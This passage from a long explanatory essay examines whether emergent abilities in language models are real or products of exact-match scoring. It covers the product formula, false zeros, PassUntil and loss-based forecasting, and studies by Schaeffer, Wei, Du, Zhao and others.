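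Each answer contains only two numbers, so exact match could not have hidden much. If a model gets a sixth of the numbers right, squaring gives an exact score of about 3%. Exact match widens the gap between Qwen3 14B and its nearest rival from 83 percentage points to 100, so most of the gap was already in the graded score. Alpay and Alakkad propose that a jump in a continuous score with no cut-offs would be evidence of a genuine discontinuity. Their result does not meet that standard, because their graded score still marks each number right or wrong, but it does not support their interpretation either.

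The table ranks the models by graded total, and any set of models sorted by score will show rising scores. The ranking doesn't follow size, since Qwen3 14B ranks above Gemma 3 27B but has about half as many parameters. The models also differ in design and training. If only Qwen3 14B made good use of the reasoning allowance, that could be enough to explain its lead.

The linear questions are a better test of the product. According to Alpay and Alakkad, exact scores in this family follow the square of the graded scores, as they should if most answers have two parts and errors are independent. They don't tabulate the graded scores by family, but we can narrow them down by subtracting the prompt score and between 0 and 1 threshold point from each graded total. Squaring the results predicts 24 to 32 fully correct linear answers in total for the eight weaker models, which gave 35. We would expect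 an excess if the two parts of an answer tend to be right or wrong together, or if some questions are easier than others. With twelve questions per model, it could also be luck.

Each prompt question has only one part, so its graded and exact scores are equal by definition. Alpay and Alakkad call the whole exercise "deliberately small" and say it is not evidence for their theorems.

### Changing the score with more models and more training runs

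Other researchers have compared continuous scores with right-or-wrong ones on larger sets of models, such as *DataDecide*, a collection of models trained on 25 bodies of text. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), scores based on the probability of the answer made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target compute. Two of those benchmarks test programming, where the answers are long. This supports the idea that small models can provide usable information about larger ones, but it doesn't test whether accuracy follows the p^L curve.

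*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the later evidence and concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once training loss fell below a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores.

Most of these comparisons, including the one with GPT-3, use one trained model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints about each digit's position. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

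At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned to handle longer numbers. A researcher who trained one model per size might therefore see a jump only because one run landed in the better cluster. With other seeds, the same sizes gave an almost straight line. The average over all seeds rose more gradually than the most common result.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the clusters. For each answer, they took the largest loss on any single token, given the correct tokens before it, and averaged these losses over the test. This measure changes continuously with the token probabilities and does not multiply them together. The two clusters remained, so exact match cannot be the only cause of the split. However, the measure depends only on the hardest token in each answer, so it ignores progress on the others. If the largest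 loss in a 40-token answer is 0.1, the chance of getting the whole answer right could be anywhere from 2% to 90%.

The researchers found a similar split in pretrained language models. Training such models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

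When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At a 10% share, some still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options. At shares above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model consistently reached that level with a share of only 10%. The smaller model's losses at a 10% share also fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group at the 0.001 significance level.

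These experiments used toy models and partly rebuilt ones, so they don't show how much GPT-3-sized models vary from one training run to the next. A split between runs also doesn't mean that average performance jumps with size. But such splits matter for the arithmetic results of Schaeffer and colleagues, who had only one GPT-3 model at each of four sizes. Their results can't separate the effect of size from random variation between runs, under either exact match or edit distance.

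## Measuring and forecasting progress before exact match rises

When researchers asked the small GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions, some apparent zeros turned out to be low but nonzero scores. Forecasting a jump requires measuring these low scores, because an accuracy of 0.2% looks the same as a true zero on a short test but leads to a very different forecast for the next model size.

### False zeros

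If a model gets each question right with probability A, the chance that it gets none of n questions right, with one attempt at each, is

(1 − A)^n.

In our earlier example of four model sizes, the billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.0067 on five-token answers. On a test of 100 questions it would score zero 51% of the time. The 10-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.0018 on twenty-token answers, so it would score zero 84% of the time on 100 questions and 17% of the time on 1,000. (The formula is exact when the questions are a random draw from a large pool. On a fixed test of uneven difficulty, a false zero is somewhat less likely.)

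A score of zero also gives an upper limit on accuracy. Setting (1 − A)^n to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The limit is about 3% for zero correct answers out of 100, and 0.15% for zero out of 2,000. The longer the answers, the higher the token accuracy these limits allow. An accuracy of 3% on fifty-token answers corresponds to a token probability of 0.93, so a model could be very good at each token and still score zero on 100 questions.

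A report of a zero score should give the number of questions, the number of attempts at each and the upper limit on the true success rate, for example "0 of 100, one sampled attempt each, below 3% with 95% confidence". It should name the decoding method, since repeating a greedy attempt adds no information. It should also include the number of outputs in the required format, because some of the rebuilt Qwen models described earlier scored near zero only through formatting failures. If the model's probabilities are available, the report should include the loss on the correct answers.

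Forecasting a pass rate takes more data than showing it is above zero, because the forecaster has to measure how fast it is growing while it is still small. The relative error of a measured pass rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 successes, or 56,000 attempts when the pass rate A is 0.0018.

### Four ways to see below the threshold

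| Method | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | Accuracy on questions of this kind | Writing and checking the questions, plus one answer to each |
| Repeated sampling | The pass rate on the questions at hand | About 1/A answers for every success |
| Log-probability of the target | The chance of one particular wording | One pass over each answer, with access to the model's probabilities |
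| Token edit distance | How close the written answer is to the target | Almost nothing beyond the original test |

Adding questions is the safest choice for sums, which a computer can generate and check. Problems that need an expert author are expensive to add, and the score may rise above zero just because the new questions are easier than the old ones.

Repeated sampling measures accuracy precisely on a few questions but provides little information about the rest. Suppose a model can solve only one type of problem, which makes up 1% of the pool. A test of 20 questions will miss that type 82% of the time, even with 100,000 attempts at each question. With so many attempts, a model can also get credit for lucky guesses. When Hu and colleagues tested whether models could name films from emoji, they accepted any output that contained the title, so a model could easily match a film called "it"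 by accident. Small and large models did about equally well on such questions, and the researchers removed 9 of the 50.

Papers often report the results of repeated sampling as pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a pass rate of 0.0018 on every question has a pass-at-1,000 of 83%. That is good evidence of some ability, but someone who asks the model once will almost always get a wrong answer.

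The log-probability of the target can be misleading when other answers are also correct. A model that usually begins with "The sum is" gives a low probability to a bare 124, and if larger models in the family tend to write wordier answers, the target's log-probability may fall while their addition improves. Hu and colleagues point out that a programming problem has many valid solutions, and that even a single number can be written with different tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary, for instance, has a token for 123, but the model could also write it digit by digit. The probability of the target is therefore a lower limit on the chance that a sampled answer is correct.

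The log-probabilities of right and wrong answers can also rise together. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.10 while that of the most likely wrong answer rises from 0.02 to 0.20. The correct answer's negative log-probability halves, from 4.6 to 2.3, and exact match under sampling improves tenfold. But greedy decoding still produces the wrong answer if both are single tokens, and a multiple-choice test with these two options would still mark the model wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as training compute grew. Anyone who tracks the correct answer's log-probability should therefore also record that of the most likely wrong answer.

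Edit distance penalizes shifted digits only lightly. If the target is 58213 and the model writes 558213, the edit distance is one, although the answer is almost ten times the target. Edit distance also falls when a model learns only the format. An empty answer is five edits from a five-digit target, while five random digits are at most 4.5 edits away on average.

I would rank edit distance last for forecasting exact match under sampling, because converting it into A requires an assumption about whether errors cluster. Using more questions and sampling repeatedly both estimate A directly, and the log-probability of the target comes close to doing so when only one wording is acceptable.

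### PassUntil

In 2023, Hu and colleagues turned repeated sampling into a forecasting method called PassUntil. It works as follows:

1. Sample answers to a question until r of them are correct, where r is 1 or 2, and count the attempts, K. The estimated pass rate is r/K. Give up after 10,000 attempts on programming problems or 100,000 on other tasks.
2. Average the pass rates over the test for each model size, plot ln(−ln A) against ln N, and fit a straight line to the smaller models.
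3. Extend the line to the size of the larger model and convert the result back into an accuracy.

The stopping rule saves work because easy questions need only a few attempts and only hard ones get thousands. Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed count most probable. It is still biased upwards, because an early lucky success makes it very high. If the true rate is 1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of 4.7%, and stopping at the second gives 1.9%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove the bias when r is 2. Some of their published pass rates, such as 0.3625, can't come from one or two successes, so they probably used a different number of successes for some questions.

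The researchers also tried fitting a separate curve to each question and averaging the forecasts. Improvement varied widely between questions. As models grew from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate rose from 0.4% to 80% on one programming problem, but only from zero to 0.8% on another. When the small models never solved a question, the researchers forecast the loss on its reference answer and converted that into a pass rate, using the relationship they had measured on easier questions.

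The table shows the forecasts for a model with 2.4 billion parameters. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. The two series of models were trained on different data.

| Test | Measured | One curve for the test | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
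| Films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% deviation given in the abstract is the relative error of the best per-question forecast. The other three per-question forecasts were off by 2%, 3% and 19%, and the whole-test forecasts by 9% to 21%. These were good results for a first open attempt. OpenAI had reported a similar forecast for GPT-4 earlier that year but hadn't fully explained its method. However, the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit. The film and date scores were also so low that an ordinary test would probably have missed them. With one attempt at each of the 41 remaining film questions, the 2.4-billion-parameter model would usually have scored zero. PassUntil's forecasts for those two tasks therefore covered progress below the apparent threshold, but not the jump itself.

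A straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. Hu and colleagues prove that if an answer takes several steps whose success rates improve with different exponents, the plot flattens as the slowest-improving step comes to dominate. A line fitted to small models then overestimates how well larger ones will do. Mixing easy and hard questions can also flatten the plot, and three of the four whole-test forecasts were too high. If a model has two ways of solving a problem and the one that starts slowly overtakes the other, the plot steepens and the forecast is too low. Hu and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the tasks on which their curves bent downwards, but they describe their test of this idea as superficial.

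GPT-3's three-digit addition shows how much a forecast of this kind depends on the size of the test. Our fitted curve gives the 6.7-billion-parameter model a score of 0.9%, or 18 right answers out of 2,000. By chance, such a model might score anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.4%. A line from 0.5% through the 8% measured at 13 billion parameters gives a forecast of 87% for the largest model, while a line from 1.4% gives 72%. The largest model scored 80%. With only 100 questions, the smaller model would have had a 40% chance of scoring zero, in which case we could not have drawn a line. This doesn't prove that the forecast would have worked in 2020, because we used the 80% score to fit the curve.

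### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Many forecasts predict a larger model's accuracy in two stages. The first predicts the model's loss from its size or training compute, and the second converts that loss into accuracy. The first stage has been more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 paper, reports that with rigorous tuning the scaling laws for loss hold even for models with a few million parameters, although it warns that extrapolating those laws takes care.

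The trouble is that the second stage magnifies whatever error the first one makes. Under the product rule, A = exp(−L × loss), so if the forecast loss is too high by d, the forecast accuracy is off by a factor of

exp(−L × d).

For a fifty-token answer and an error of 0.02, L × d is 1, so the forecast is off by a factor of about 2.7. If the true exact-match accuracy is 20%, the forecast is 7% or 54%, depending on the direction of the error.

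This may be less serious than it sounds. At 20% accuracy, the loss on a fifty-token answer is only 0.032 per token, so an error of 0.02 is more than half the loss being forecast. An error of 10% in the loss changes the accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, whatever the length of the answer. The accuracy of the forecast therefore depends on whether the first stage predicts the loss on these particular answers to within a few per cent, or only to within a few hundredths of a unit.

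However, percentage errors grow as forecasts extrapolate further. If the forecaster's exponent is too low by 0.05, the forecast loss will be 26% too high after a hundredfold increase in model size. The accuracy forecast will then be 42% when the true accuracy is 50%, and 5.5% when it is 10%, so the percentage error is larger at low accuracies.

The second stage has its own errors. In 2024, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families, with no model larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The link with training compute typically weakened as it did on ARC Challenge. The log-probability of the correct option correlated most strongly with compute and accuracy least, and the expected ordering of the scores held in 82% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the measure of correlation.

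Dividing by the total probability of all the options makes the score hard to forecast, because it then depends on the wrong options too. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel their effect, and neither does using the Brier score, although it had removed the jumps from LaMDA's results a year earlier. A score can therefore be smooth and still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues proposed forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but left this to future work.

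Loss on general text predicts task performance less reliably than loss on the answers. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues that had related general loss to task performance. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, or was too noisy or had too little trend to fit.

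They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one body of text seemed to learn faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code. The 39% is not a general success rate for forecasts, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its trend was close to a straight line after a simple transformation. They therefore counted smooth S-shaped curves as failures. Some of the irregular trends also depended on the experimental set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a regular trend in another.

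### How large the errors are now

Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* predicts accuracy directly from training compute instead of predicting loss first, on the grounds that errors compound across the two stages. The researchers fitted their curve to training runs that used less compute, then forecast accuracy for runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, which is scored by exact match.

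These forecasts are useful, but they cover only the rest of a rise that had already begun. The researchers left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were noisy and disturbed the fit.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied pass rates closer to zero. They repeatedly sampled answers to 128 GSM8K problems from models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, then tried to forecast the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute from the results of the others. Forecasts from compute became reliable once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error was then around 10% of the negative log pass rate, whether models had one attempt at each problem or a hundred. With an error of that size, the forecast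 for a true pass rate of 10% would fall between about 8% and 13%.

They also related the pass rate to the probability that each model gave to a reference solution. On GSM8K, the constants in this relationship hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. This is encouraging for the second stage, but a forecaster would still have to predict the large model's probability separately to use the relationship. The final forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the key constant was stable over only about a hundredfold range of compute. All the models came from one family, Pythia, so it's unclear how far either result applies to other families.

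The third approach replaces general loss with a measure closer to the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* has a model read solutions written by experts or stronger models, and records token by token how well its predictions match them. For example, it records whether the solution's next token is among the model's five most probable choices. The researchers have 80 scores of this kind and choose the one that extrapolates best within the early data.

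They tested this on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. From the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 from compute. The new scores gave the best forecast on only half the benchmarks, but they avoided the largest misses. The researchers have not tested such forecasts across model sizes or on hard reasoning problems, where they would be most useful.

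### Forecasting from below the jump

Few studies forecast a jump using only models that come before it. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried this for multiple-choice tests. They sorted the questions by difficulty for small models and measured the share of probability that each model gave the correct option. As models grew, performance on easy questions improved, then worsened, then improved again, while performance on hard questions worsened and then improved. These opposing trends kept overall accuracy roughly flat until performance on easy questions began to improve for the second time, when accuracy rose sharply.

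One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to one that would be correct without the "doesn't".

Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On three tests, this matched the later rise better than an S-shaped curve fitted to the overall score. Splitting the questions mattered because the smooth score they used still jumped on two of the tests, including BIG-bench arithmetic. But they located each jump by eye on the complete curve and chose the type of curve for each group after seeing its shape, and a forecaster working before the jump could have done neither.

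According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make the jumps easier to forecast. One newer method is to look inside the model for a component that the ability depends on. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) applies this method to induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, which relies on a component that lets the model look back at the previous token. In 30 small models with the same configuration, when this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, typically 975 training steps (about 15% of training) in advance.

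This method forecasts when an ability appears during training, not the model size at which it appears, and it requires knowing in advance which component to look for. Even then, the component can form without the ability. The researchers built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, and prevented ten models from acquiring induction. The component still formed in all ten, giving a false alarm each time. A stricter rule that also required other signs of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

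## Does a jump made by the scoring rule count as real?

Searching a model for early signs of an ability, as the induction study did, is worthwhile only if something inside the model changes when the ability appears. Since 2023, some people have argued that nothing does, at least not abruptly, and that emergent abilities are a mirage. Their argument has three premises:

1. The jump appears under exact match.
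2. It disappears when the same outputs receive partial credit.
3. What disappears with a change of score belongs to the score.

They conclude that the model itself did not change abruptly.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the word "mirage" in their title but claimed less than this. By emergent abilities they mean "sharp and unpredictable changes in model outputs" on specific tasks as models grow. They argue that for a fixed task and model family, a researcher can choose one score that creates such a change and another that removes it, so the abilities "may be creations of the researcher's choices". Their claim is about outputs, and they did not look inside the language models they tested. They also did not rule out genuinely emergent abilities.

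Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is an empirical claim that has to be checked for each task, and the third is a general principle about what we can infer from scores.

### Jumps that survive partial credit

GPT-3's arithmetic roughly satisfies the second premise, since its edit distance improved more gradually than its exact-match score. In his 2023 reply to the critics, Wei points to a BIG-bench task that doesn't satisfy it. When the model transliterates text into phonetic symbols, the loss on the correct answer abruptly starts to fall much faster. He also cites the tasks in his 2022 paper where performance jumped even under partial-credit scores.

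Exact match can magnify a kink in the loss curve, but it can't create one. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters has a loss of 1 per token on a five-token answer, which gives an accuracy of 0.7%. If the loss has been falling as a power law with an exponent of 0.1 and that exponent holds, accuracy at 100 billion parameters will be 1.9%. If the exponent changes to 1 at 10 billion, accuracy will be 61%. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a theory of this kind by Caballero and others, in which emergent abilities are real and occur where one power law changes to another.

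Wei also cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. The product formula can't produce that curve from steady progress, because p^L rises whenever p does. Either the token probabilities fell for a while, or the score depends on something else, such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the most extensive evidence against the second premise in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve sets of questions. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, rather than model size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

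On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until loss had fallen to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. The researchers saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) about every 43 billion tokens for the three models they trained longest, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. This gave around 60 or 70 points per curve, so gaps between the tested models can't explain the change near 2.2.

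Multiplying token probabilities can't explain the bend on MMLU either, because the answer is a single letter. The cut-off in multiple-choice scoring might have explained it, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the average probability of the correct option, but the bend remained. Even slight progress would have changed that score. For example, if a model starts from equal probabilities and raises the odds of the correct letter against each of the other three by about 10%, the letter's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.27. A flat average could still hide gains on some questions and losses on others, as Wu and Lo found.

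This evidence refutes the general claim that continuous scores always remove the threshold. It doesn't test the narrower claim about exact match, because the only exact-match tests among the four were the two versions of GSM8K, which Du and colleagues did not rescore. They also found a bend followed by a gradual climb rather than a sudden jump. But the bend would remain if they plotted the scores against model size, as long as loss falls smoothly with size.

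### When a smooth score measures the wrong thing

Du and colleagues also argue that some of the smooth curves on the other side of the debate are misleading. One earlier study, by Xia and others, had found that the probability of the correct option improved smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply with the problem mentioned earlier, that wrong options can become more probable too. In Xia's own results, right and wrong options began to separate only near the end of training. Until then, the models were getting better at producing plausible options but not at telling right from wrong. (The objection doesn't apply when the options' probabilities add up to 1, because then one option can gain only if another loses.)

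Their objection to the Brier score is more surprising. With four options, the score adds up four squared gaps, taking 1 as the ideal probability for the correct option and 0 for each of the others. Consider two models that ignore the question:

- One always gives option A a probability of 1. When A is correct its penalty is 0, and otherwise it is 1 + 1 = 2. If each letter is correct equally often, the average is 1.5.
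- The other always gives each option 0.25. Its penalty is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, can improve without a model getting any better at identifying the right answer. On four-choice questions, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score improved before pre-training loss fell to 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, so the models had only become less overconfident in their guesses.

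The same problem may affect the LaMDA results, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each penalty by the number of options. If so, uniform guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest LaMDA model would have beaten it. The curve would be smooth, but most of it would show models approaching the level of guessing. Even if they are wrong about the calculation, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reasonably concludes from the exchange that a threshold on a continuous score can be important if it marks the point where a model starts to do better than guessing.

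### Abrupt learning of a single token

When the answer is one token long, the product formula has only one factor, so one-token tasks are a good place to look for other causes of abruptness. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined such tasks in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size with different random starting points. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9.

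The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from run to run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some runs of the smaller models never learned it.

The researchers then looked at the attention heads, the units that make up each model's attention mechanism. Around the time of the jump, some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens. Copying up to 16 of these new attention patterns into the checkpoint from before the jump recovered most of the improvement.

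A graph of probability can exaggerate a jump by hiding progress among very small values that the loss would show. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the loss in a separate experiment with an artificial task. A small transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss on individual output bits stayed flat for long periods, then dropped steeply. In the case they examined closely, two attention heads focused on the relevant inputs at the same time. The loss on a single token is a continuous score and involves no product, so the second premise fails for this task.

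Parts of a model can change gradually even when its loss falls suddenly. In the artificial task, knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a model could come close to the right method without reducing its loss. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes a similar result from his own work on a related problem. Error and loss fell abruptly, but the model's weights on the relevant inputs had been growing more gradually.

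A smooth loss curve can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding sudden improvements. If a model learns a thousand patterns, each suddenly but at different times, its average loss will fall almost smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this happens throughout training. They grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways and found breakthroughs that the overall loss had hidden, both in artificial arithmetic and in English text. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives another example, from a version of the language model BERT with altered training. The model's performance on phrases improved in distinct jumps while its overall loss on held-out text declined gradually.

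All these studies followed models during training, so they show that learning can be abrupt in time, which isn't the same as an abrupt difference between models of different sizes. If the timing is partly random and larger models usually learn sooner, the share of runs that have the ability by the end of training may rise gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size might still see a jump, as Zhao and colleagues found.

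### Counting words in a small Shakespeare model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) claim to have found an abrupt change that no scoring rule could have created. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, repeated the training with five random seeds, and collected 30,000 characters of output at each checkpoint. They counted a word as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text.

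Training and validation loss fell smoothly, but several other measures changed together around steps 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

Hong and Hong's main evidence is the index of dispersion. They split the output into blocks of 21 words, counted the correct words in each block, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. The index is 1 if correct words occur like rare random events, and lower if they are more evenly spread. The index for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while the index for incorrect words rose from a low value to near 1. Hong and Hong interpret this exchange as a sign that the model had reorganized itself, and they argue that the index avoids Schaeffer and colleagues' objection because it is continuous.

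However, this exchange would happen even if the model improved gradually. Suppose each word is correct with probability s, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a block then has a mean of 21s and a variance of 21s(1 − s), so the index for correct words is

D = 21s(1 − s) / 21s = 1 − s.

By the same calculation, the index for incorrect words is s. As s rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers' other statistical measure, which compares the whole distribution of counts with that of rare random events, would shift in the same way, so the two measures are not independent evidence of a reorganization.

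The same objection applies to the length of correct words. Suppose each character, including the space at the end, continues or completes a real word with probability q. A one-letter word then comes out right with probability q² and a three-letter word with probability q⁴. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability for one-letter words roughly triples, from 25% to 81%, while the probability for three-letter words rises tenfold, from 6% to 66%. Longer words therefore become a larger share of the correct ones even if q rises steadily.

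The objection also applies to Hong and Hong's measures, because they start by marking whole words right or wrong. Calculating a continuous statistic from those marks doesn't recover the partial progress they leave out. Some of the results do need another explanation, such as the temporary peak in the number of different incorrect words. The model may have begun producing longer words before it could spell them, and there are far more possible three-letter strings than one-letter ones. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they have not connected their statistics to changes inside the model.

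### Only 38 will do

The third premise is that whatever disappears when the score changes is made by the score. But a smooth curve of edit distance also disappears when a researcher switches to exact match, so by the same reasoning the gradual improvement would be made by edit distance.

A better reason to prefer token probabilities for questions about the model is that, under sampling, you can calculate the exact-match score from them but not the reverse. A 1% chance of giving a ten-token answer could mean that every token has a probability of 0.63, or that nine are certain and one has a probability of 0.01.

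Wei objects to the premise for a different reason. If you ask ChatGPT for 15 plus 23, you want 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he considers partial credit for it unhelpful and arbitrary. He thinks benchmarks should measure the behaviour people care about, because researchers use them as targets for improvement.

He is right that people usually want the whole answer, but that doesn't show whether the model changed abruptly. Exact match also distorts nothing in his example, because 38 is a single token for GPT-3. Exact-match accuracy under sampling therefore equals the probability of that token, ignoring the end marker.

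A model doesn't always become useful at the point where its exact-match score jumps. GPT-3's largest model got 80% of three-digit additions right, which looks striking on a graph but would be too unreliable for bookkeeping. If a task requires 99% accuracy, the model becomes useful only well past the apparent threshold. But a model that is right only 5% of the time may be useful if someone can easily check its answers and ask again.

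Barak illustrates the problem with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the heights vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. An athlete who averages 90 centimetres will clear the hurdle about 2% of the time, and one who averages 110 centimetres will clear it about 98% of the time.

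A coach who measured only successes would be wrong to infer that the athlete's legs had suddenly become stronger. But the successes are real, and they are what counts in a race. The third premise is therefore too strong. A jump in the success rate doesn't establish a jump in the underlying ability, but it can still be a real change in what the athlete or the model can do.

Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under a different scoring rule, but he denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, particularly those involving reasoning, require several things to go right together. In those cases the task itself imposes the all-or-nothing requirement, and exact match only reflects it.

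### When nobody knows the parts

Giving partial credit for a task requires knowing its parts. This is easy for a sum, because the correct digits are known in advance. Barak points out that for many real tasks we may not know how to break the problem into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Even if researchers can precisely predict the loss of a model trained with ten times the compute of an earlier one, they may not be able to predict which new tasks it will solve.

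Suppose a task requires three skills, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the task 0.8% of the time. When the first two skills each improve to 99%, success on the whole task rises only to 1%. When the third then improves to 90%, success rises to 88%. To testers who know about only the first two skills, this jump seems to have no cause, although a test of the third might have shown steady progress.

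This is a serious problem for edit distance and for the probability of a target answer, because both need a known answer. It matters less for repeated sampling, which needs only a way to recognize success, as long as successes are common enough to appear in the samples.

### What the product formula can settle

The dispute over whether a jump is "real" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the model's internal workings changed suddenly, whether its usefulness did, and whether people could forecast the jump. A model's internal progress may be gradual while its usefulness jumps, and people may or may not be able to forecast that jump.

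The product formula shows that exact match can jump without a jump in token probability. It doesn't show that token probability changed gradually, because p is an input to the formula. In the earlier five-token example, accuracy rises from 0.7% to 61% between 10 and 100 billion parameters. Either a constant exponent of 1 or an exponent that changes from 0.1 to 1 at 10 billion parameters would produce that rise.

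A researcher could tell the two apart by testing a model with 5 billion parameters. Its accuracy would be 0.005% with the constant exponent and 0.5% with the changing one, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test in either case. Its loss would be 2.0 in the first case and 1.07 in the second, a difference that is easy to measure. But even if the loss fell smoothly, the model's internal mechanisms might not have formed gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes which changes in behaviour reflect genuine changes in a model's mechanisms as an open question.

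The formula can give the probability of a correct answer, but it can't measure how useful that answer is or how often a user can tolerate a wrong one.

Wei agrees that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact match, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He noted that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, while some abilities, he said, were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Later forecasts have done better than that for some scores, mostly once the scores had begun to rise. A kink in the loss is still hard to forecast because the curve before it may give no sign of it. If the random seed affects when an ability appears, a forecast based on size alone can give at most a probability.

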